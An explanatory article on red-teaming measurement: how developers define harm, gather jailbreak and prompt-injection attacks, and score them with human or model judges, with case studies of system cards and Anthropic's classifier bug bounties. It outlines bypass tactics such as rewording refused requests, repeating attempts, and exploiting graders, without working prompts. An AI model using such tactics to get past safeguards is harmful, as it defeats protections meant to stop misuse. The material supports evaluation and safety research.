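# When AI developers define, collect and score the attacks on their own models

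## What do attack, label and robustness score mean, and who produces each?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Companies that build large AI models do this before releasing a model, mainly to learn whether a user could get its help with something like building a weapon or committing fraud. They publish some of the results, many of them as percentages, in a long safety document usually called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate on one test of 8.5% for the new model and 27.0% for its predecessor.

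To produce a number like that, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, somebody has to come up with the attacks, and somebody has to go through the answers and mark the bad ones. Often one company does all of this, for a model it is about to sell.

### One request, from policy to percentage

A hypothetical developer has a chatbot, and its usage policy lists what the model must not do. Each entry, such as fraud, is a harm category, and the full list with its definitions is a taxonomy. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for help with fraud and has added a filter on its outputs. Both the training and the filter are safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use.

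Now the staff want to know how well the safeguards work. They write down 200 attack goals in the fraud category, one of which is an email that poses as a bank and asks customers for their passwords. The model refuses if a user asks for this email outright, so contractors reword the request in ways that might get past the refusal. The test uses one version per goal. Each version is an attack, an attempt to make the model do what its policy forbids. The reworded email request is a jailbreak, because a user is trying to get an answer that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the instructions are in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page, and the user may well be the victim. OpenAI's 8.5% figure is for prompt injections.

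The model replies that it won't write the email, but then describes what makes such emails convincing, so that customers can spot them. The label, harmful or not harmful, records whether the attack succeeded. The success criterion is the written rule for deciding this, and the judge is the person or system that applies it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature on red teaming and found several kinds of judge, often used in combination. Some researchers use a list of refusal phrases and count any answer that contains none of them as a success. Others use a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a general language model with grading instructions, or a person.

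Suppose the invented developer uses a language model to label the replies, and it labels the one about the bank email as not harmful and marks 12 of the 200 goals as achieved. The attack success rate, or ASR, is 12/200, or 6%. In the system card, the developer can report that figure or say that the tested model resisted the attacks for 94% of the goals, which is a robustness score. OpenAI used the second form when it announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

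Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the ASR, despite its name, is a share of goals, not of attacks. If testers try 15 attacks on a goal and one works, they may count the goal as achieved. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time then has a 14% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>) of achieving the goal at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI's 8.5% is likewise the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios. The figure for a single attempt would be lower.

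Judges also make mistakes. Say that experts reread the invented developer's 200 answers and find that 15 are harmful under the rule as written. The judge caught 10 of those, and it also flagged 2 of the 185 harmless ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful, is 10/15, or 67%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful, is 2/185, or about 1%. For the simple case of one answer per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the relation between the true rate α and the score one should expect as

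expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is 7.5%, and the formula gives back the 6% that the developer was going to publish.

### Why "harmful" is a choice

The experts' 7.5% is correct only under the rule they applied. One company might forbid its model to produce a usable fraudulent message. Under that policy the reply about the bank email is harmless, since it contains no such message. Another company might forbid any detail that would help someone commit fraud. Under that policy the reply is harmful, because a list of what makes a fake email convincing is as useful to the forger as to the customer. A sensible company could adopt either policy, and reading the reply more closely won't settle which is right. The first keeps the model useful to a bank that wants to warn its customers, and the second is safer if a large share of the people asking are fraudsters.

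If 14 of the 200 answers are of this kind and the judge had passed them all, the stricter policy raises the number of successful attacks from 12 to 26 and the ASR from 6% to 13%, even though the model, the attacks and the answers are unchanged.

Such answers occur in real tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's September model, describes a case in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders flagged answers like this for their procedural detail, even though many of the answers discouraged drug use. Someone who works at a needle exchange might well call the same answer good advice. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that looks for refusal phrases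 counts this as a successful attack. Classifiers can disagree about it, depending on whether their taxonomy includes misinformation, and a human reader may well decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

A more precise definition doesn't by itself make a score a measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and the score would have nothing to do with safety. Someone has to justify the definition before the judge's accuracy matters. Where the rule is a company's policy, the ideal judge in their framework is an expert who decides whether a response violates that policy, so even a perfect judge only measures how well the model keeps to its developer's rules.

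### Who fills each role

Defining harm, collecting attacks and scoring answers are separate jobs that three different parties can do, so it helps to ask who does each.

Developers write almost all of the definitions. Anthropic tests its models on areas within its own Usage Policy. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under OpenAI's own safety policies. A company needs rules for its product, and it makes sense to check whether the product follows them. But "safe" in these tables means "within the developer's policy", and a reader who skips the definitions will take it to mean more.

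Outsiders play a larger part in collecting attacks, though developers still do most of the work internally. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models, such as GPT-Red, which it instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's methods. At Anthropic, internal policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then plays that user in conversation. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for adversarial testing and lists in-depth tests that its safeguards team runs with external experts. Some outside firms specialize in attacking models. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts on cyber tasks against Fable 5.1, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the same model, using tasks that Gray Swan had designed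 independently. OpenAI's 8.5% also comes from a Gray Swan benchmark.

Even when an outsider supplies the attacks, the developer may still define what counts as a successful one. In some scenarios, Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate a software flaw. Anthropic's system card says that its current policy permits this and that the attacker produced no working exploits. Under a policy that forbade such inputs, getting the model to write them would have counted as a successful attack.

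The developer also does most of the scoring, usually with an automated grader that its staff have set up. Anthropic grades each long conversation against a rubric for the relevant risk area, and its policy experts also read transcripts. The company ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house.

Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice at a 2024 workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Two years later, her description still fits most of what is in a system card, but not some of the attacks.

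### Where a conflict of interest can act

In medicine, "conflict of interest" describes a person's position, though in ordinary speech it is close to an accusation. A committee of the US National Academies defined it in 2009 as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* says explicitly that the conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it. The University of New Mexico likewise treats a finding of conflict as a judgment about the situation, without implying that the person in it has behaved unethically.

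A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, meaning that its position rewards one answer. Its primary interest is to find out how often the model gives harmful help. Its secondary interest is to release and sell the model, which is easier when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. The conflict exists even if everyone involved is honest.

A developer's interest in a good score can affect the result before the test starts, when the developer chooses the rule. The staff of the invented company have used their chatbot for months and know that it tends to refuse and then keep talking, so they can probably guess which of the two fraud policies would give it a better score. Both policies are defensible, so the staff could pick that one without lying.

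It can act again when people settle the borderline cases. No rule covers everything, so graders will disagree about many answers like the one about the bank email. If the people deciding would all be a little happier with "not harmful", their decisions will tend to lean that way, even though each one is small and has reasons behind it. When the true rate is a few percent, a small number of decisions can double or halve the score.

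Outsiders find it hardest to see when a developer changes the rule after the results are in. Suppose the invented developer starts with the strict policy and gets 13%. The staff think that looks too high, so they reread the flagged answers, find that many seem harmless, and narrow the rule, which lowers the result to 6%. Each step is reasonable, but if the first result had been 3%, they might not have reread the unflagged answers as carefully.

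Developers have to revise their rules as models and threats change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards with the latest ones. Revisions can make the rules stricter or looser. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a stricter test on influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway opinion, in which partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful. It loosened its rules on software flaws when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The new model kept the safeguards of the earlier Fable 5, except that it may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic said this supports defensive security work, which is plausible. Whatever the reason, the change would affect a score, because some answers that needed a jailbreak in June were allowed in July.

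### The pressure in the other direction

A developer also has a strong reason to want the true figure, because someone else may later find a weakness that its own testers missed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had by then spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Then researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model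 off for everyone until July 1.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the bypass had only reached requests that the filter blocks out of caution. Anthropic may well be right, but it still lost its newest product for nearly three weeks. It trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests.

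This pressure is real, but it affects what a developer knows more than what it publishes. A company can protect itself with a harsh internal test and still publish the more favorable of two defensible numbers. Some of what the companies publish does count against them, though. OpenAI builds one of its main benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly. Anthropic says it deliberately grades responses to single harmful requests conservatively, so that it can see more kinds of failure. It reported that without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds), Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of these requests, down from 96.34% for Opus 5.

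## How much can the definition of success change a robustness score?

Academic researchers usually have no model to sell, but few of them write their own definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. Only five define harm themselves, and 23 give no definition. Most of the others take one from earlier work or leave it to the model that does the scoring. Fifty-three papers also reuse an existing taxonomy. Their sources include the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so an independent researcher may well be applying a developer's idea of harm.

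Studies that borrow the same definition of success are easier to compare. But researchers borrow different definitions, and these are often built into the software they use, where few readers will look for them.

### Eight judges, the same answers

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having eight judges score the same answers. They ran one attack on two small Meta models, Llama-2 from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the 76 papers reuse most. The first author read and labeled all 1,040 answers, counting 48 successes across both models. The eight judges, which reflect common practice, were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four sets of grading instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table compare each judge with the first author's labels.

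| Judge | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
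| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest figure, 1.9%, and the highest, 7.7%, both describe the same 520 answers from Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier, which is part of a public benchmark of the same name, flagged 10 of them, and OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 40. Llama-2 is the weaker model under HarmBench, but Llama-3 is weaker under Moderation. The human reader found little difference between the two models, and the other six judges put them within one percentage point of each other. Only Moderation's gap is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

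Some of this comes from definitions and some from error. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 successes, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Whether an absurd fake news story counts as a success depends on the definition. Llama-3 answered one such request with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, which HarmBench let pass as parody but two other classifiers flagged for violence. Moderation's high score comes from error. The human reader rejected 34 of its 40 flags, and 32 of those 34 answers were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The service checks only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

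A rule that counts refusing to help with a bomb as helping is not a reasonable definition of success, so the 7.7% overstates how much the choice between reasonable definitions can change the score. Without Moderation, Llama-3's scores range from 1.9% to 6.3%, still more than a threefold difference.

A judge can also match the human reader's total while flagging different answers. GPT-4o, given a rating scale but no stated criteria, flagged 48 answers, as many as the human reader, but 16 of them were answers the human had not flagged. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, passing 918 and flagging 10. They split over the remaining 112, which include 39 of the 48 that the human reader flagged.

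Using a rating scale also requires choosing a cutoff for success. The same GPT-4o judge rates harm from 1 to 5. With identical answers and ratings, the ASR over both models is 4.6% if a rating of 3 or more counts as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 counts, a convention that Wan and colleagues found in the literature. Another GPT-4o judge, with a scale from 0 to 10, gave almost nothing but zeros and tens, so changing the cutoff barely changed its ASR. A reader who doesn't know the cutoff, or how the ratings cluster around it, can't tell whether a different cutoff would have changed the reported ASR much.

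These differences matter less when a model fails badly. Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, which the eight judges scored between 65.8% and 97.1%. All eight scored it far higher than the first attack, so any of them would have revealed the failure. But developers mostly report rates of a few percent, and at that level a handful of borderline answers makes up most of the score.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on a single human reader, who wrote the labeling rule after a trial run on other answers. The rule counts an answer about weapons or hacking as a success if it gives steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work, but counts fake news only if it could plausibly hurt someone. Another reader might have found 35 successes or 60, and some judges that look inaccurate in the table would then look better. The spread between the judges doesn't depend on the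 human labels, but it comes from one English dataset, two small and fairly old models, and a set of judges in which GPT-4o was the only language model. The test also left out the list of hazards that normally goes into Llama Guard's instructions, which may have made that classifier perform worse.

### What two scores need in common

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, list three things a person would need to know before comparing two attack success rates (ASRs): the success criterion, the distribution of goals, and the conditions. The distribution of goals is which harmful requests the test is supposed to represent, and in what proportions. The conditions are what the attacker may do, such as how many attempts are allowed. Together, these three define the true success rate, α, which is the probability that an attack on a goal drawn from that distribution meets the criterion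 under those conditions. Because nobody has an expert to rule on every answer, the test uses a judge as a stand-in for the criterion. The published ASR is therefore an estimate of α, based on a sample of goals and an imperfect judge.

A comparison between two attack success rates (ASRs) has to meet two requirements. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the two true rates are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because the two figures measure survival over different periods. The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that each ASR is a decent estimate of the true rate it stands for.

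Published comparisons can easily fail the first requirement. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established rival, but they collected 392 answers to each request for their own attack and picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer per request. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 14% chance of at least one success over 15 attempts and a 98% chance over 392 (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>), so extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack.

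Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent a Llama-2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests published by Chu and colleagues, without any disguise and 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single plain attempt on this model and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but it looks as if repeating a plain request can achieve much of what the attack methods did.

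A developer can reasonably publish either the single-try or the many-tries success rate, but the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. The single-try rate is more relevant to someone who asks once and gives up, and the many-tries rate to someone who can run a script for a few hours.

Some of the requests used to test the models also don't clearly violate a usage policy. One of the 160 asks the model to explain how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no sensible reading of a usage policy forbids. In the adult-content category and a few others, models gave "harmful" answers to 80% to 94% of requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case. Seven requests were borderline, often because they only asked whether the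 model *could* do something, and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had concluded from a success rate above 80% in this category that attacks were getting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break an explicit prohibition.

Padding of this kind makes a model look worse than it is, so a developer has good reason to object. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at the research organization FAR.AI tried to remove it in *ClearHarm*. They complain that existing test sets include requests for medical advice and extreme political arguments, which some developers allow. Other requests are dual-use. For example, most of what someone needs to build a hate-speech bot is also needed to build any social media bot. Their set has 179 requests about weapons and malicious code, chosen so that no developer should want its model to answer them. In their internal tests, many attacks that had looked very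 effective on older sets did significantly worse on this one, though the announcement gives no figures.

A company that switched to such a set would probably report a lower ASR for an unchanged model. It would have a good reason to switch, since the new requests test catastrophic misuse better. But they include nothing about fraud, harassment or self-harm, so the lower ASR would cover fewer kinds of harm.

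### How a judge's mistakes get into the score

As with the bank emails, the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), which is the share of all answers that are harmful and caught plus the share that are harmless and flagged by mistake. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally weak, with α = 0.5 for both, and a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The first model gets an expected score of 0.46 and the second 0.60. The judge's TPR and FPR on each model can be worked out from these numbers. Accuracy, the share of answers the judge gets right, is TPR × α + (1 − FPR) × (1 − α). With α at 0.5 and accuracy at 0.8, TPR − FPR must be 0.6. The expected score is half of TPR + FPR, so that sum is 0.92 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. The judge therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30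 on the second.

The judge is stricter with the second model's answers, perhaps because of their style, so the model appears 14 points weaker. Using one judge for both models doesn't prevent this, and neither does publishing the judge's overall accuracy, which is the same in both cases. Someone who knew the judge's error rates for each model could correct the scores, but studies seldom report those rates.

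False positives distort the low rates that developers publish more than they would distort high ones. If a model's true rate is 1% and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, the expected score is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the reported successes would be harmless answers. With the same judge, a model that never gives a harmful answer would be expected to score 2%.

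Judges do treat models differently in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, found that their judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also used two judges to measure the success rate of one attack on two later Claude models. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so the judges disagreed about which model was more robust.

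A larger and more recent example comes from medicine, where the danger is overconfident advice rather than an attack. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used two language models to score the same 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano marked 1,147 answers as unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 marked as safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. The two judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by under 5 points for answers from Grok 4.3. The paper was testing a prompt meant to make the models more careful, which improved safety by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to the other.

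Judge errors inflate the success rate more when an attack gets many tries, because each try is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, 392 tries will again produce at least one "success" for 98% of the goals. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, think something like this happens in real studies. One attack they examined makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once they accounted for the judge's false alarms.

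### How good are language-model judges?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges on 596 answers that people had already labeled. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Between 81% and 94% of the answers those three flagged were in fact harmful, so most of their mistakes made the tested model look safer than it was. Ignoring false alarms, the least sensitive of the three would give an attack success rate about a tenth of that given by the most sensitive.

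Schwinn and colleagues found mistakes in the other direction. They ran several attacks on four open models, used an automated judge to pick out apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of these. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts are clear.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, and the judges did little better.

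The result is less damning than the title suggests. One judge had already flagged every answer in the collection as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the collection lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A judge could do no better than a coin flip on these hard cases and still be accurate overall. But an attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers that a judge has flagged, and four fifths of the flagged answers here were false alarms.

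Using several judges does not always solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for several kinds of request, their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Accuracy also varies by subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit violence. A score averaged over many harm categories will therefore be most trustworthy for the harms that judges spot most easily.

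Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of child-safety risks, asked 30 parents to decide whether answers were acceptable. When a second parent relabeled 30 of the cases, the two agreed on 78%, which gives a kappa of 0.525, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It would be odd to expect a machine to agree with parents much more than they agree with one another.

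An outside evaluator who distrusts a developer's definition of harm might write a new one and have a language model apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 language-model judges a written definition of what was unsafe and a set of requests labeled by professional annotators. Then they changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even a neutral question on a sensitive topic as unsafe. On requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

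The judges could follow instructions. Most had no trouble with an absurd rule that made only ball sports unsafe, although Claude models got between 15% and 45% of the cases wrong when the requests were dangerous for other reasons. When the researchers kept the same rules but replaced the word "unsafe" by asking the judges to sort cases into class 1 and class 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. With no definition at all, they were about as accurate on the standard policy as when they were given it. The most likely explanation is that safety training leaves a model with a fixed boundary for "unsafe", which a paragraph of instructions hardly shifts.

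The altered definitions were deliberately strange, and models might apply a small, realistic policy change more faithfully. Most of the tests also involved requests rather than answers. Still, an evaluator who writes an independent definition and uses a large company's model to apply it can end up applying something close to that company's policy. Alloula and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, draw the same conclusion.

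### Do judges favor their own family?

A more obvious worry is that a model will grade other models from the same developer too leniently. Researchers have looked for this effect many times, with mixed results.

There is some evidence that language models can overrate their own answers to ordinary requests. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine language models and a team of trained people rated more than 5,000 answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers, and those of related models, higher ratings than the human scores justified. A small Llama model did the opposite. The researchers, all at Amazon, left out potentially harmful requests, so the study doesn't show how these judges would treat a dangerous answer.

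Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspect that much of the apparent self-preference is confusion. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to judge other answers to it badly, and may pick its own almost by chance. They therefore compared how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers another model's equally wrong answer. This accounted for 89.6% of the effect on average, and only about half of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. Their questions were mostly about subjects such as mathematics, code and summaries, so this correction doesn't settle the matter for safety either.

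Four studies from 2026 did look at safety or something close to it. The largest effect is in *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), which covers conversations about mental health and companionship. On a scale from 0 to 5, a Gemini judge gave Gemini's messages 4.14 on average, while judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same messages 3.16. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges were slightly harsh on messages from their own model families. But the Gemini judge was lenient with every family, averaging 0.70 points above the other two judges across all messages, so much of the gap isn't due to it favoring its own. The study's only human reference was one psychologist, and the small lab behind it was introducing its own judge.

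In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), models from four companies judged one another's answers to 50 cases. Judges were more lenient towards their own company's model, enough to raise a 50% chance of a favorable verdict to about 59%. The p-value was 0.04, which is about the lowest possible because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models. Leaving out the own-company judge changed the apparent order of the models.

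The other two papers found almost no favoritism. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that a Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the rest on a five-point scale, but a GPT judge put them 0.39 points ahead and a Gemini judge 0.35, so Claude models apparently behaved better on that test. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced each model's same-company judge with one from DeepSeek, and the share of safe verdicts changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which could be chance. However, that judge was one of a panel of three, which would have diluted any favoritism.

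Family bias in safety scoring seems real for some judges and small for most. It is much smaller than the ordinary differences between judges, such as the 1,147 disagreements to 15 over the clinical answers. Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee impartiality either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favor models that tend to answer as they do, whoever made them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

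### Room to choose, on both sides

These studies show that a company could get a better score without lying, but none of them found a developer picking a favorable judge. In most of them, the scores varied even though nobody wanted a particular result, and an honest evaluator would run into the same variation. Outsiders can't tell from a published score whether a company picked its method to get a better number, because they see only the judge and cutoff it settled on, not the ones it tried and dropped. A developer would publish the same 1.9% whether it chose the HarmBench classifier because it is well known or chose it after seeing seven worse scores.

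If a company's changes of judge, cutoff and test set nearly always lowered its ASR, that pattern would be better evidence, because innocent explanations would become less plausible. Anthropic's stricter test on influence operations is a change in the other direction, but one case is weak evidence about a whole industry.

People who attack models have the opposite incentive from developers. A researcher with a new jailbreak wants a high success rate, and so does a company that sells protection against jailbreaks. The 392 tries, the harmless requests about adult websites and the false alarms that Schwinn and colleagues counted all raise the success rate, so academic figures are not a neutral standard for checking a developer's. For the same 520 answers from Llama-3, a company selling the model could report a success rate of 1.9% and a company selling filters could report 6.3%, each using a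 judge from the research literature.

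## Where do developers draw the line around an attack on their own models?

In 2025 Anthropic let hundreds of outsiders attack a new set of filters, and it published enough detail for anyone to rescore the results under a different criterion. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, read the user's messages and the model's answers and block content that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed content, such as mustard recipes, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas.

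### What Anthropic counted as a universal jailbreak

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which the paper defines as ways of prompting that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draw out detailed, specific information. Anthropic did not expect the filters to stop every harmful answer. It had an untrained attacker in mind. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a novice who gets help with two of them, and can't tell whether the help is correct, is still far from having one.

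Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws within a scope the company sets. Its partner was HackerOne, which organizes bounties for other firms. Anthropic chose ten questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten the jailbreak got the model to answer. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom took an active part, and paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants put in 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in their abstract reflects the low end of that range.

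Language models graded the answers that attackers obtained. A model without safety training first answered each question, to show what an attacker could get without safeguards. A language model turned those answers into a checklist of key facts, and a grader model counted how many of the facts an attacker's answer contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safety training. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

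In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. The filters held for five days, and then four participants, one of them a team of two, got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, partly because the attacker had to adapt it for some questions. It ruled that the other two did not meet the contest's definition. All four participants won prizes, which totaled $55,000.

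Here is how the two tests come out under different criteria.

| What counts as beating the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| **Bounty, ten questions** | |
| All ten, in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives | No report (the best answered five) |
| All ten, in at least half the detail | No report, after Anthropic set one aside |
| More than six, in at least half the detail | 9 of 113 reports |
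| Any one question, in at least half the detail | More than 30 reports |
| **Public challenge, eight questions** | |
| All eight, by a method that Anthropic judged universal | 1 participant |
| All eight, by a universal or borderline method | 2 participants |
| All eight, by any method | 4 participants |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog during the challenge that the all-or-nothing goal disappointed him, because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic's criterion makes sense for the novice whom Sharma and colleagues describe, but less sense for a trained chemist who is missing one step. For someone worried about the chemist, the 30-odd reports that answered the easiest question matter more than the fact that no report answered all ten.

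The looser counts probably exaggerate the danger, though. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. Many high-scoring answers were long and full of tangents, and earned points on the checklist but weren't nearly as useful as an unguarded model's answers. The strictest count, in which the best participants answered five questions, may understate what they could have done, because they were paid once they reached half the detail and had little reason to keep going.

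Anthropic set aside one report that at first seemed to answer all ten questions. An error in the deployment had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged the answer, and Anthropic classed this as a fault in the deployment, not in the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but it makes no difference to an attacker which component leaked. A year later, Anthropic's own researchers listed reliable infrastructure among the requirements for security.

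The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. But this test used a different criterion from the bounty's. An answer could count as harmful if it covered 25% of the topics in an unguarded answer, as long as at least two of them were harmful and a further check confirmed that it answered the question.

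The second number is a baseline. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the model. With both filters on, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.5%. With no safeguards it was only about 16%, probably because participants had altered the questions so much that even answers from a model without safeguards no longer counted as successes. The filters still produced a large reduction, but someone who saw only the 0.5% would naturally compare it with 100%.

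### The same test a year later

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, report on the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new filters need far less compute and refused just 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. In a new round of the bounty, with eight questions and a top prize of $35,000, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. One attacker found what the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got answers to all eight, and the researchers conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

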